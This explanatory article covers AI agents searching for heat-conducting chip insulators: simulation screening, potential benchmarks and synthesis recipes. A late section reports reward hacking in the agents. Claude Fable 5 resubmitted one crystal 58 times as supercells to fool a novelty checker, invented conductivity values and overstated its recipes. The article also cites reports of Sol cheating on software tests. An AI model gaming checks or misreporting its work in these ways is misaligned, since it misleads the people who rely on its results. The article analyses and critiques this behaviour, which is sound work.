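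The case for using the agent is stronger in harder searches. Planning by a language model gave larger gains as the number of elements rose from three to five and the possible compositions multiplied. When Malik and colleagues tightened the stability limit, the fixed pipeline lost much of its advantage because errors in the less compute-intensive potential mattered more. The methods that planned were less affected. The agent also found about ten types of crystal symmetry per run, compared with three for the pipeline, although the pipeline covered more compositions. That variety could help a search for heat conductors, since the arrangement of atoms strongly affects how far phonons travel.

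The results apply only in part to Discovered Materials. The main test used mixtures of metals, which would short-circuit a chip, although the team found similar trends in oxides and other compounds. The generator and potentials were also both trained on the Materials Project, so they may share the same gaps and make the search look easier than it is. The score also ignores the cost of running the language model, which is reasonable if each query represents weeks in a laboratory, but much less so if it represents a simulation that takes minutes.

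### What people still contribute

Discovered Materials wants its agents to learn from laboratory work as well as simulations, so it has to decide how to record experiments. Some researchers favour formal templates, or even computer code, that describe each step in a fixed format. The founders tried templates but gave them up after finding that many of the most useful observations, such as how viscous a liquid feels, are easier to describe by talking freely to a language model.

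Free text can capture details that a template has no field for, but it also lets an experimenter forget to record something basic like the humidity, which a required field would prevent. The founders say the same experiment often gives different results because of small changes that nobody wrote down. A template for the basic settings, with free text for everything else, would address both problems.

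In the same online discussion, a commenter who first worked on machine learning for exploratory synthesis in 2012 doubted that the company could automate the whole process. In the commenter's experience, only systems that assist an expert succeed. The commenter expected progress to slow once the process included real experiments, and expected people to spend much of their time reviewing results and correcting the harness's instructions.

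This is one person's judgement, but the founders largely agreed. They said experiments are too expensive and too hard to reproduce for a model to improve by trial and error alone. Their method is to have experts review the agents' work, turn those reviews into rubrics (lists of grading criteria), and have language models apply them. They expect this to bring the models close to the level of a human expert. In *MADE* the agent needed no expert during a run, but it relied on a simulation that answered every query consistently, which a laboratory cannot do.

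## How simulation screens the proposals

An agent may propose a crystal that could never exist. A typical screen runs four calculations on each proposal: it lets the atoms settle, compares the crystal's energy with that of competing materials, checks that the crystal's vibrations will not pull it apart, and estimates its thermal conductivity. The last calculation takes far more computing time than the first, so removing bad candidates early saves time.

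### Quantum calculations and faster imitations

All four steps depend on the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard way to calculate these from quantum mechanics. It reduces the computation by treating the electrons as one cloud of varying density instead of following each of them. The computation still grows steeply with the number of atoms, so it is impractical to run DFT on every idea an agent proposes.

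Machine-learned interatomic potentials, the faster models that scored the crystals in *MADE*, approximate DFT. Developers train them on the energies and forces that DFT has calculated for millions of atomic arrangements. For a new arrangement, the potential predicts each atom's share of the total energy from the positions of that atom's neighbours, usually those within 0.6 nanometres. Most designs then calculate the force on an atom from how the total energy changes as the atom moves.

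Estimating a material's stability takes hours with DFT and minutes with a potential, according to *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026). Settling the atoms is faster still. *Mat3ra adds support for NVIDIA ALCHEMI* (Shibayama and Nakamoto, 2026) reports settling 4,000 structures in about three minutes on one GPU, though both authors work for Nvidia, which makes the GPU and the software. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut the time needed to calculate thermal conductivity from weeks to minutes in *Probing the Limit of Heat Transfer in Inorganic Crystals with Deep Learning*. If each calculation takes ten minutes, seven GPUs can get through 1,000 crystals a day, which would require 14,000 machines at two weeks per crystal.

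The physics models that Fernholz says the founders of Discovered Materials trained are probably interatomic potentials, which the founders mentioned in the online discussion of their benchmark. The August press release gives no details of the models' design, training data or accuracy. The founders may have trained a public potential further on materials of interest, which would cost far less than training one from scratch. The potentials' predictions are not final in the benchmark, where Discovered Materials describes the candidates as verified by DFT and the grader recomputes their thermal properties.

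The language model does not have to do any of this arithmetic. *El Agente Potente* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) presents a system in which language models only plan the standard simulations and choose the next step, while fixed code runs the calculations and validates the results. A model can still choose a poor calculation, but this division makes it harder for the model to fabricate the result.

### Settling the atoms

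An agent's first guess at the atomic positions is usually slightly wrong. In a step called relaxation, the software calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms a little in the direction of those forces, adjusts the unit cell, and repeats until the forces have almost vanished. The crystal may change a good deal, and two different proposals can settle into the same structure, so the software removes duplicates afterwards.

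### Energy above hull

The relaxed crystal's energy is then compared with that of everything else its atoms could form. Suppose elements A and B have only one known compound, AB, and forming it releases 0.50 electronvolts per atom. On a chart of energy against composition, pure A and pure B lie at zero and AB lies at −0.50. The straight lines from A to AB and from AB to B form the convex hull, which marks the lowest energy that any mix of these known phases can reach at each composition.

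An agent now proposes A₃B, in which a quarter of the atoms are B and the hull lies at −0.25 electronvolts per atom. If the crystal's energy is −0.20, it is 0.05 above the hull and could release that energy by splitting into A and AB. If its energy is −0.30, it is more stable than the mix of A and AB and becomes a new corner of the hull, with an energy above hull of zero.

Materials slightly above the hull can still last. Diamond is above it because graphite is the more stable form of carbon at ordinary pressure, but diamond lasts because its atoms cannot rearrange at room temperature. Schlesinger and colleagues cite a finding by Sun and colleagues that about half of the experimentally reported crystals in a large database are on the hull, and that 90 percent of the others are within 0.067 electronvolts per atom of it. They treat materials more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the hull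 as unlikely to be makeable, the same limit that *MADE* used for its hits.

The hull includes only compounds in the database, so if a competing compound is missing, a candidate will look more stable than it is. This matters most in unfamiliar chemistry, where an agent is most likely to find something new.

### Vibrations, stiffness and electrical response

A crystal can keep its structure even when its atoms have a lower-energy arrangement available, just as a ball in a hollow high on a mountainside rolls back after a nudge even though it would have less energy in the valley. Energy above hull measures how far up the mountain the crystal is, and the vibration test checks that it is in a hollow rather than balanced on a ridge.

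For this test, the software shifts atoms slightly, by 0.003 nanometres in the work of Li and colleagues, and uses the resulting forces to calculate the frequency of every pattern in which the atoms can vibrate. If the forces in some pattern push the atoms further away instead of pulling them back, the square of the frequency is negative, so the frequency is an imaginary number, and the crystal would change into something else. The test assumes a temperature of absolute zero, so it also rejects some crystals that heat would stabilise.

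Discovered Materials requires its benchmark candidates to pass a vibration test, but the criteria it lists set no limit on energy above hull. A candidate can therefore pass if it is at a local energy minimum, even one with much higher energy than the most stable phase or mix of phases of the same composition.

The company also asks for a Young's modulus (resistance to stretching) of at least 20 gigapascals and a shear modulus (resistance to sideways distortion) of at least 6 gigapascals. Software can estimate both by straining the unit cell slightly and measuring how much its energy rises. Window glass would pass easily, with a Young's modulus of roughly 70 gigapascals and a shear modulus of roughly 30. Li and colleagues found that the shear modulus correlates with thermal conductivity more strongly than any other property they compared, so a crystal that conducts heat well enough will probably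 be stiff enough too.

Most potentials cannot predict the dielectric constant because they learn only energies, forces and stresses, which do not show how a crystal's electrons respond to an electric field. Researchers can calculate that response with DFT or train a model on it directly. Microsoft's *Advancing AI for materials with MatterSim* describes one such model, MatterSim-MT, a successor to the company's MatterSim potential. Microsoft first trained it on more than 35 million structures covering 89 elements, then trained it further on electrical and magnetic properties.

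### Calculating thermal conductivity

Phonons, the vibrations that carry heat in an insulator, differ widely in speed and in how far they travel. An accurate calculation therefore adds up their contributions one by one:

k = Σ c · v² · τ

For each phonon, c is its heat capacity per unit of volume, v is its speed in the direction of the heat flow, and τ is its lifetime, the average time before it scatters. This is the earlier formula for k applied to each phonon separately, with the mean free path written as speed times lifetime. The factor of one third disappears because v now measures speed in only one direction. The average values given earlier for diamond imply a lifetime of about 22 picoseconds, compared with less than 0.2 picoseconds for silicon dioxide.

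Heat capacities and speeds follow from the forces already calculated in the vibration test, but lifetimes are much harder to calculate. Real atomic bonds resist squeezing more than stretching, which allows two phonons to merge into one, or one to split into two. If bonds behaved like ideal springs, phonons would pass through one another without scattering, and a perfect crystal would have an infinite k. To measure this asymmetry, the software shifts pairs of atoms at the same time and compares the forces, often in hundreds of separate calculations. It then solves the Boltzmann transport equation, which balances the heat that phonons carry against the rate at which they scatter.

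A small error in the forces can cause a large error in k because the uneven part of each force is small. Suppose the springlike part of a force is 0.30 electronvolts per ångström (a tenth of a nanometre) and the uneven part is 0.018. A 1 percent error in the total force, about 0.003, is a sixth of the uneven part. The scattering rate depends on the square of the uneven part, so k comes out 27 percent too low or 44 percent too high. Random errors partly cancel across many atoms, but consistent errors, such as those from a potential that makes every bond slightly too soft, do not.

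Even with perfect forces, the result can be wrong if the calculation leaves out a kind of scattering. Theorists first predicted a thermal conductivity of 2,240 watts per metre per kelvin for boron arsenide, which would have rivalled diamond. Experiments later gave about 1,000. Much of the difference came from four-phonon scattering, which the first calculation left out and which still takes too much computing time to include in a large screen.

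### How accurate the potentials are

Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark with a continuously updated leaderboard, compares how well potentials predict crystal stability and thermal conductivity. For stability it uses the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of stable crystals that a potential identifies) and precision (the share of its picks that are stable). A perfect F1 score is 1.

The conductivity test covers 103 crystals at 300 kelvin, or 27 °C. As Matbench Discovery's *MLFF Phonon Modeling Metrics* explains, each potential relaxes the crystal and calculates its k, and the benchmark compares the result with one from DFT. The main error score is called κSRME, where κ is another symbol for thermal conductivity:

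κSRME = 2 · Σ |k(potential) − k(DFT)| / (total k from potential + total k from DFT)

The sum in the numerator runs over the contributions of individual phonons. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Comparing only the totals would hide errors that cancel. If DFT assigns 70 units of heat conduction to one group of phonons and 30 to another, and a potential reverses them, both totals are 100 but the score is 0.8. The potential's total is correct only because its errors cancel, so it may fail on another crystal.

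| Potential | Added to the benchmark | F1 for stability (higher is better) | κSRME (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHGNet | March 2023 | 0.613 | 1.717 |
| MACE-MP-0 | July 2023 | 0.669 | 0.682 |
| eqV2 M | October 2024 | 0.917 | 1.771 |
| MatterSim v1 | December 2024 | 0.862 | 0.575 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | March 2025 | 0.925 | 0.170 |
| Prophet-OAME-MBD | September 2026 | 0.928 | 0.065 |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | October 2026 | 0.935 | 0.081 |

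DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT led the overall ranking in late November 2026. Prophet-OAME-MBD had the lowest conductivity error, about a ninth of MatterSim v1's less than two years earlier. Agreement with DFT is closer still for total conductivity, where EquFlashV2, one of the leaders in July, differed by about 4 percent on average.

A potential can predict stability well but be useless for calculating conductivity. The model eqV2 M has an F1 score of 0.917 for stability but almost the worst possible conductivity error. It predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy, which introduces small inconsistencies. The other three models in the ranking that do this also have conductivity errors of about 1.7. An agent that chose its potential by the stability score alone could therefore get worthless values of k.

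These scores measure agreement with DFT, not with experiments. Predictions are also easier for crystals that resemble the potentials' training data than for the strange ones an agent may propose. *Beyond the Benchmark*, an invited talk at an American Physical Society meeting, discussed how hard it is to test the potentials on truly unfamiliar materials. None of the 49 models in the ranking is listed under Discovered Materials' name, so readers can't use the leaderboard to compare the company's potentials with the rest.

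### A search through 640,000 crystals

In their 2025 study, Li and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, ran such a screen on all 3,240 possible pairs of 81 elements. They searched each pair for crystals with up to four atoms in the unit cell and kept those within 0.2 electronvolts per atom of the hull. This produced 113,381 structures, to which they added 529,222 that were more complex or less stable. Only 37 percent of the total passed the vibration test, leaving 236,574 crystals whose conductivity the team calculated with MatterSim.

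Most of the crystals had a thermal conductivity between 1 and 10 W/m·K, and fewer than 1 percent exceeded 100. MatterSim predicted that 968 would exceed silicon's 145. The team checked the most promising crystals with DFT and confirmed more than 20 new ones that conduct heat better than silicon. They calculated four-phonon scattering for only some of these, and it could lower a few of the values.

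The researchers conclude that diamond has the highest k of any structure they searched, and very likely of any stable crystal at ordinary temperature and pressure. The first claim is well supported, because their basic calculation leaves out some scattering and so tends to overestimate k, and they used DFT to recheck the crystals that MatterSim had placed above 500. They would have missed a better conductor than diamond only if its true k were more than four times MatterSim's estimate. The second claim is an extrapolation, because no one can search every crystal with many elements and large unit cells. But the team noticed that compounds of three elements rarely conduct heat better than the best two-element compounds of the same elements.

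Discovered Materials requires a k of only 20, which is below that of silicon or diamond. In the team's comparison with reference values, MatterSim's predictions were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, so a crystal with a predicted k of 25 could easily have a true k of 17 and fail. The company's harder requirement is electrical insulation. More than half of the high thermal conductors that the team lists after DFT checks are metallic. One of the others is a compound of aluminium, silicon, carbon and nitrogen, 0.04 electronvolts per atom above the hull, with a calculated k of 275 to 317. It would still need a low dielectric constant, which the study did not calculate.

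Microsoft and its university partners have tested one result in the laboratory. The search had picked out a form of tantalum phosphide, a compound that chemists had made before but had not considered as a heat conductor. Researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas made it, and colleagues at the University of Illinois measured a k of 152 in the best samples, slightly higher than silicon's. The DFT calculations had given 211 in two directions and 109 in the third, for an average of 177.

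The match is encouraging, but it covers only one material. The comparison is also slightly inexact, because tantalum phosphide is metallic and the DFT figure leaves out the heat that electrons carry. Being metallic, tantalum phosphide also could not insulate a chip's wires.

### Why an accurate screen can still pass mostly bad candidates

If good materials are rare, false alarms can outnumber the real finds even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 crystals, of which 100 are stable. The screen has a recall of 90 percent, so it passes 90 of the 100. It also wrongly passes 2 percent of the 9,900 unstable ones, or 198 crystals.

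| | Truly stable | Truly unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 100 | 9,900 |
| Passed | 90 | 198 |
| Rejected | 10 | 9,702 |

The screen passes 288 crystals, and only 31 percent of them are stable. If 1,500 of the 10,000 were stable, the same screen would pass 1,350 of them and 170 unstable crystals, so 89 percent of those passed would be stable.

The second case is close to the leaderboard test, where about 15 percent of the crystals are stable. The top model's scores on that test work out to a recall of 94 percent and a false-positive rate of 1.3 percent, and 93 percent of its picks are correct. At the same rates, if only 100 of 10,000 crystals were stable, the model would pass 94 stable crystals and 129 unstable ones, so only 42 percent of its picks would be correct. An agent that explores unusual chemistry may well search a pool with a similarly small share of stable crystals. Discovered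 Materials also needs high conductivity and a low dielectric constant in the same crystal, so even fewer candidates will be true successes.

Developers can reduce the problem by adding a second check. *Matbench Discovery*, the preprint that accompanied the benchmark, recommends using potentials to choose which candidates to check with DFT. In the first example, that means 288 DFT calculations instead of 10,000. If DFT then ruled out nine out of ten of the bad crystals, about 20 would remain alongside the 90 good ones. But because the potentials were trained on DFT results, the second check cannot catch errors in DFT itself.

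### Why a stable crystal may be impossible to make

Energy above hull compares a crystal with competing compounds after every reaction has finished. It does not show whether any reaction produces the crystal. Another compound may form sooner and use up the ingredients, or the atoms may move too slowly to form the crystal's structure.

Schlesinger and colleagues illustrate this with two oxides almost equally close to the hull. LaGaO₃ is 0.033 electronvolts per atom above it and LaNb₃O₉ is 0.031. When chemists heat lanthanum oxide with gallium oxide, no competing compound releases much more energy as it forms than LaGaO₃ does. But when they heat lanthanum oxide with niobium oxide, a different compound, LaNbO₄, forms and releases more energy than LaNb₃O₉ does. Any LaNb₃O₉ that forms also tends to react with leftover ingredients and turn into LaNbO₄. Chemists have made both target materials,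 but LaNb₃O₉ is more likely to come out impure.

The team rated each recipe with a score that McDermott and colleagues had proposed to combine these effects, where lower is better. LaGaO₃ scored 0.040 and LaNb₃O₉ scored 0.102. The team used 0.1 as a rough limit because 92 percent of 2,495 successful published reactions scored below it. They then generated 2,673 new oxides with Chemeleon, the generative model that also supplied crystals in *MADE*. Forty percent were within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the hull, but only 16 percent also had a recipe that scored below the limit. The true share may be even lower, because the potential that the team used tends to overestimate the stability of generated crystals.

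Models that predict directly whether a material can be made did not solve the problem. Chemists seldom publish failures, so these models learn from successful experiments, and most of them predict success too often. Three of the four that the team tested classed at least half of the new oxides as makeable. Even among crystals more than 0.2 electronvolts per atom above the hull, where success would be exceptional, those three classed 39 to 66 percent as makeable. The fourth, SynthNN, classed 14 percent of all the new oxides as makeable, possibly because its developers had trained it on a wider range of artificial formulas.

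The 16 percent figure does not apply directly to Discovered Materials, because the recipe score assumes that two solid ingredients react when heated. Chipmakers usually build films from vapour, which can produce crystals that heated powders would never form. But temperatures must stay low enough to protect finished wiring, which gives atoms less chance to arrange themselves properly.

### Why amorphous films escape these methods

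A film may be amorphous, meaning its atoms do not form a regular crystal. The calculations above rely on a small repeating unit cell, which an amorphous film lacks. Its atoms have no single arrangement to relax into, and many of its vibrations do not travel as waves with a definite speed and lifetime, so the sum over phonons does not apply. Energy above hull also does little to predict whether the film will last, since a glass normally has more energy than the most stable crystal of the same composition, even if it lasts for centuries.

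Researchers can simulate an amorphous material by melting a block of hundreds or thousands of atoms, cooling it quickly and tracking how heat moves through it. They have to repeat this with several blocks because each one freezes differently. A simulated melt also cools far faster than any real one. The founders of Discovered Materials wrote in the online discussion that potentials have reduced the computing needed to simulate so many atoms, but that it may be a while before they are accurate enough for amorphous materials.

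## What the company's benchmark found, and how the agents gamed it

Discovered Materials tested seven leading language models on its own search problem and published the results as Material Discovery Bench. The models produced more than 500 candidates that passed the simulations, but only one came with a recipe that seemed worth trying in a laboratory. Some models raised their counts by submitting the same crystal repeatedly.

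### The task and the scores

Discovered Materials built the benchmark with experts from industry and academia. Each model worked as an agent for about eight hours, using simulation tools to search for insulators that could carry heat out of stacked chips. Each crystal it submitted came with a synthesis recipe. A crystal counted only if it met all of the company's limits on conductivity, dielectric constant, stiffness and stability.

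The table compares the results with scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a separate set of 70 research tasks led by Stanford researchers. Those scores are the share of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Materials found per run | Plausible recipes | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 1 | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 0 | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | 0 | no score |
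| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | 0 | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 0 | 7.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 0 | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | 0 | 3.3% |

The two rankings are similar except for Fable 5, which nearly matches Sol on the Stanford tasks but finds fewer than half as many materials. Fable 5's attempts to game the benchmark may be part of the reason, since a duplicate takes time and earns no credit once the checker catches it. The two tests also used different harnesses, which could affect any model's score.

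Small gaps in the company's ranking may be luck. Sol made 80 novel submissions, an average of 4.0 per run, which suggests about 20 runs. If its finds came at random, that average would have a standard error of about 0.45, so its lead of 0.6 over Opus 5 is only weak evidence that Sol is better.

The company calls this the first benchmark for "agentic materials discovery on real-world semiconductor chip problems". The claim depends on the restriction to chip problems, because Malik and colleagues had published *MADE*, a test of agents that search for crystals, seven months earlier. The more useful innovation is that Discovered Materials also asks for a recipe and has promised to try making what the models find.

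### What counts as one of the 500

Discovered Materials published recipe grades for four of the models, which together made 505 novel submissions (222 from Opus 5, 160 from Fable 5, 80 from Sol and 43 from Kimi K3). Those submissions alone would account for the "over 500" materials in the company's announcement.

The totals are hard to reconcile with the averages. At 1.7 materials per run, Fable 5 would have needed about 94 runs to find 160, compared with about 20 runs for Sol. Either some models had many more runs than others, or the 505 include materials from earlier runs or crystals that missed one of the limits. A model's share of the total is therefore a poor guide to its ability.

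The word "new" is also narrower than it sounds, because it refers only to thin films. EconoTimes reported a definition limited to films made under specified manufacturing conditions. In the online discussion of the benchmark, the founders said more simply that nobody had made the material as a thin film before. They added that most of the candidates are structures that do not appear in the scientific literature.

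Under either definition, a compound that chemists have grown in furnaces for decades can count as new. This makes sense for chipmakers, who need a film and gain little from a material that exists only as a powder. But the company's phrase "previously unknown materials" is stronger than the definition supports. An agent may have reproduced a crystal from its training data instead of designing it. This is plausible because the language model in the LLEMA experiment returned almost only known materials when it worked alone.

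A search of published records can also miss a match, because chemical companies do not publish every film they make and two records may describe the same substance differently. For example, Microsoft's MatterGen team made an oxide of tantalum and chromium in the laboratory and presented it as new. Critics later showed that the X-ray data also fitted a compound whose structure chemists had reported in 1972. In the older compound, tantalum and chromium atoms occupy the same set of positions at random. MatterGen assigns one element to each position, so its version looked like a different crystal.

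Some of the 500 materials are variations on the same idea. Fable 5's diamanes, for example, differ mainly in their number of layers, but each counted as a separate composition.

### One plausible recipe

The grader sorted the recipes into three groups according to whether an expert would try them:

| Model | Would not attempt | Could attempt, but unlikely to succeed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
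| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 (81%) | 14 (18%) | 1 (1%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 143 (88%) | 20 (12%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 214 (96%) | 10 (4%) | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

The grader rejected 91 percent of the recipes outright. The grades add up to 510, five more than the number of novel submissions, perhaps because a few materials had more than one recipe, but the difference is too small to affect this result.

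The most common fault was that a recipe had no reasonable way to form the intended phase. It might put the right elements on the wafer but leave them in the wrong arrangement. Discovered Materials describes many of the recipes from Opus 5 and Kimi K3 as critically flawed or dangerous to try.

Recipes are harder for agents than crystals partly because agents get less feedback on them. An agent can simulate a crystal in minutes and change it if its conductivity is too low. No comparably fast simulation predicts what will form when several gases react on a hot surface, so the agent has to rely on published methods for similar materials. Those methods are less useful for candidates that differ more from known films.

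The single plausible recipe is weak evidence that Sol writes the best recipes. Sol wrote about 16 percent of the graded recipes, so it would have had about the same chance of producing the only success even if all four models were equally good. The share of recipes rejected is more informative. Sol's was much smaller than Opus 5's, and the gap is too large to be luck if the recipes were independent. Sol's smaller advantage over Fable 5 could be luck.

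"Plausible" means only that the grader thought an expert would attempt the recipe. *The AI Material Hunt That Begins Inside the Fab* (2026), a blog post by the web-hosting company HostZealot, calls the recipe "reproducible". That would require someone to have made the material and someone else to have repeated the process, but Discovered Materials was still trying to make it for the first time.

### A language model as the grader

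Researchers in thin-film deposition, from recent PhDs to professors, wrote the rubric for judging the recipes. A language model graded each recipe against it, and the researchers reviewed and calibrated the grades.

The rubric's main advantage is that the company can reject bad recipes before paying for experiments. The founders estimate that one attempt at making a material takes about two weeks, so trying all 505 in sequence would take more than 19 years. A single experiment in an attempt often costs hundreds of dollars. Many faults are hard for a non-specialist to spot, because a recipe can name real equipment and sensible temperatures and still produce the wrong crystal. A rubric lets the company apply a specialist's checks to every recipe without asking the specialist to read them all.

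Other researchers have had encouraging results with this approach. *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested a language model as a judge of synthesis recipes and found that it could greatly reduce the need for expert reviewers while remaining reliable. But the recipes came from published papers, so somebody had already made the materials. Judging a recipe for a material that nobody has made is harder, even for experts.

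Calibration against experts shows that the grader's ratings match theirs, but only experiments can show whether the experts are right. A new deposition method might look wrong to a specialist and still work. If the company tries only the recipes that pass, it will never learn how many good ones the grader rejected. It could estimate the number by trying a few of the 44 recipes rated possible but unlikely to succeed.

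The grader could also err by passing bad recipes. If all 505 recipes were unworkable and the grader wrongly passed one in every 200, it would pass two or three. Finding one plausible recipe is therefore consistent with none of them working, for the same reason that an accurate simulation can pass mostly bad crystals when good ones are rare.

A language model may also score a confident, detailed recipe above a better one with less detail, or give higher scores to recipes in the style of models from its own family. This risk will grow if the company uses the rubric to improve its agents, as it plans to. The agents could learn to write recipes that score well, which would raise the share rated plausible even if no more of them worked.

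### One crystal, 58 submissions

Reward hacking means meeting the letter of a measured goal while missing its purpose. Discovered Materials saw it mainly in the Claude models. In one earlier run, Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by building supercells, which are larger blocks made from several copies of a crystal's unit cell. The company's novelty checker tested only whether the unit cell was unique, so it accepted each supercell as another material. Opus 5 did the same, submitting one material ten times in a run.

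A simple crystal shows why this works. This one is an illustration and does not come from the benchmark. Its unit cell is a cube with an atom of element A at the corner and an atom of element B in the centre. Stacking two cubes gives a cell twice as tall:

| | Original cell | Doubled cell |
|---|---|---|
| Size (nanometres) | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 |
| Atoms in the cell | 2 | 4 |
| Positions of A | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½) |
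| Positions of B | (½, ½, ½) | (½, ½, ¼) and (½, ½, ¾) |

The positions are fractions of the cell's width, depth and height. Repeating either cell in all directions puts the same atoms in the same places, so both describe the same crystal. But a program that compares the cells' sizes, numbers of atoms or lists of positions will find a difference.

An agent can make many such copies. There are seven ways to double a unit cell, 13 to triple it and 35 to quadruple it, although some of these are equivalent in a symmetrical crystal. Fable 5 averaged 1.7 materials per run, so 58 accepted copies would have matched the total from 34 ordinary runs.

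The usual remedy is to reduce each submission to its smallest repeating unit before comparing it with the others. This catches exact copies, but a tiny shift in one atom can make the two halves of a doubled cell differ, so the software no longer finds the smaller unit. Letting the atoms settle first often undoes the shift. The checker also needs a tolerance for small differences that is loose enough to catch copies but strict enough to keep different crystals separate.

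Duplicates are a problem even when nobody is trying to cheat. Martirossyan, Egg and colleagues found in *All that structure matches does not glitter* that only about 40 percent of the structures in one widely used crystal dataset were unique.

### Made-up conductivity values

In another run, Fable 5 made 15 submissions in a row with an invented thermal conductivity. The instructions asked for only "measured" values, meaning results from a simulation. For the three-layer diamane, Fable 5 gave 660 watts per metre per kelvin without running the calculation.

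That guess may well be close to the true value, since it lies between the values the model had calculated for two and four layers. Because the number looks plausible, a reviewer would have to check whether the agent had run the simulation to catch the guess.

The invented values could not have improved the final result, because the grader recomputed the thermal properties of every submission. Fable 5 had been told this in its harness but made up values anyway, which let it skip a slow calculation and move on to the next candidate. In a search without that second check, an invented value could lead people to make a material in the laboratory that nobody had properly screened.

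Fable 5 was also too confident about its recipes. Midway through the run, it wrote that the diamanes had a "proven recipe template", although the benchmark's grader rated none of its recipes as plausible.

These faults matter to the company's own search as well as to its benchmark, because that search runs on Anthropic's models, as Fernholz reported.

### Lost context and loops

OpenAI's models tried to game the benchmark less often, but Discovered Materials says they became "agitated/fatigued/confused" during long runs. In one summary of its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it might need "some relaxation time" and considered a calming walk or quiet reading. HostZealot adds that some agents lost context or got stuck in loops.

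These passages sound like a tired person complaining, but they are poor evidence that the model was tired. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of exhaustion after long, repetitive work, so a model may produce similar complaints when its own record is long and repetitive. Some of the odd wording may also come from OpenAI's summaries, which customers see instead of the model's full reasoning.

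An agent can lose context because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and every simulation result adds to it. One of Fable 5's runs contained 638 messages. When the text no longer fits, the harness has to remove or shorten the older parts. If the shortened version leaves out that a certain crystal failed, the agent may propose it again and get the same result. That result may later be lost too, so the agent could keep proposing the same crystal. Repetition can also lead to more repetition, because a model generates its next words partly by continuing patterns in the preceding text.

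Some of this may be due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes changing two settings for a test made of puzzle games. One kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other compacted older text to save space. In one game, no leading model had got beyond the first level with the official harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. OpenAI had a reason to want a flattering explanation for its low scores, but the size of the change suggests that a benchmark of long runs measures the harness as well as the model.

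An agent that has lost the record of a crystal from its context may submit it again by accident, which can also look like cheating. Lost context is a much less likely explanation for 58 submissions of one material in ever larger cells.

### How the company responds

The founders say they read the models' reasoning, look for reward hacking, and then fix whatever allowed it. They have found ways to prevent the tricks they know about, but the models' ability to find others keeps surprising them.

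This works well when a model writes down its plan, as Fable 5 did when it wrote that each extra diamane would add another high-scoring candidate, but less well if the model leaves out the trick or the developer provides only a summary of the reasoning. It also comes late, since the company may already have paid for a run of up to 100 million tokens.

Changing what the benchmark rewards could prevent more of the problem. The company could count families of materials instead of single compositions, so that a ninth layer of diamond would add nothing to the score. It could also reject submissions that lack a simulation record for every reported value. When someone in the online discussion asked about separating the score the agents see from the result the company wants, the founders replied that so far they had mostly fixed problems afterwards.

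The company is now offering $200,000 for a solution to each of five open problems in materials science, partly to measure whether AI models are making real progress, according to *1 Mio. Dollar für fünf ungelöste Materialprobleme der KI* (Schock, 2026), a German summary of a TechCrunch report. One problem is to explain why cuprates, a group of copper oxides, conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Another is to find a way to calculate the structure of the boundary between silicon and silicon dioxide. In the company's internal tests, leading models largely failed at these problems. An agent cannot raise its score on them by submitting many small variations, but checking an answer will take much more expert work than checking a crystal.

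### Why another test found Sol less honest

The founders said they had not had the same trouble with Sol, which they called "much more well behaved" than the Claude models. But in June 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that Sol cheated on software tasks more than any other public model it had tested.

A developer had a similar experience in August. *Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, 2026) describes a system in which one agent supervised others as they planned and wrote code. The system scored 94 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, before the developer discovered that Sol had started to cheat.

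Both findings can be correct because cheating depends on the opportunities a task offers. A software task often ends with automatic tests, which an agent may be able to pass without solving the problem. In the materials benchmark, the grader recomputed the thermal properties, so the main weakness was in counting new crystals. A model may be good at finding one kind of loophole and miss the other. Training could add to the difference, since a model trained heavily on software with automatic tests has had more chances to learn that passing them is enough.

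METR set out to test models' behaviour, while the founders noticed cheating as they reviewed their own runs. Their description of Sol is an impression from one type of task, and they may have missed tricks that did not appear in its reasoning. The company's own experience is still more relevant to its work than METR's result, as long as the task stays the same. METR's result becomes more relevant if the company asks Sol to write simulation code or analyse laboratory data with automatic checks.

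### Cheating in a swarm

If Discovered Materials' agents share their results and one succeeds by submitting a supercell, the others could learn the same trick. Removing the duplicates from the final list would not be enough, because other agents could already have seen the trick. The company would do better to check each submission before it enters any shared memory and to keep rejected tricks out. Honest failures should stay in so that other agents don't repeat the same search.

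## Making and testing the materials in a laboratory

To learn whether a candidate works, people have to grow it as a thin film, check which crystal has formed and measure how well the film carries heat. An attempt can fail at any of these steps.

### Growing a thin film

In physical vapour deposition, a solid source turns to vapour in a vacuum chamber and the vapour condenses on a wafer. Heat can vaporise the source, or ions can hit it and knock atoms loose, which is called sputtering. Physical vapour deposition works with almost any solid, but the atoms travel mostly in straight lines, so they coat the top of a narrow trench better than its walls. If the source contains several elements, some may leave it faster than others, which gives the film the wrong composition. Atoms that land on a cool wafer may stick before they reach their places in the crystal, leaving the film amorphous.

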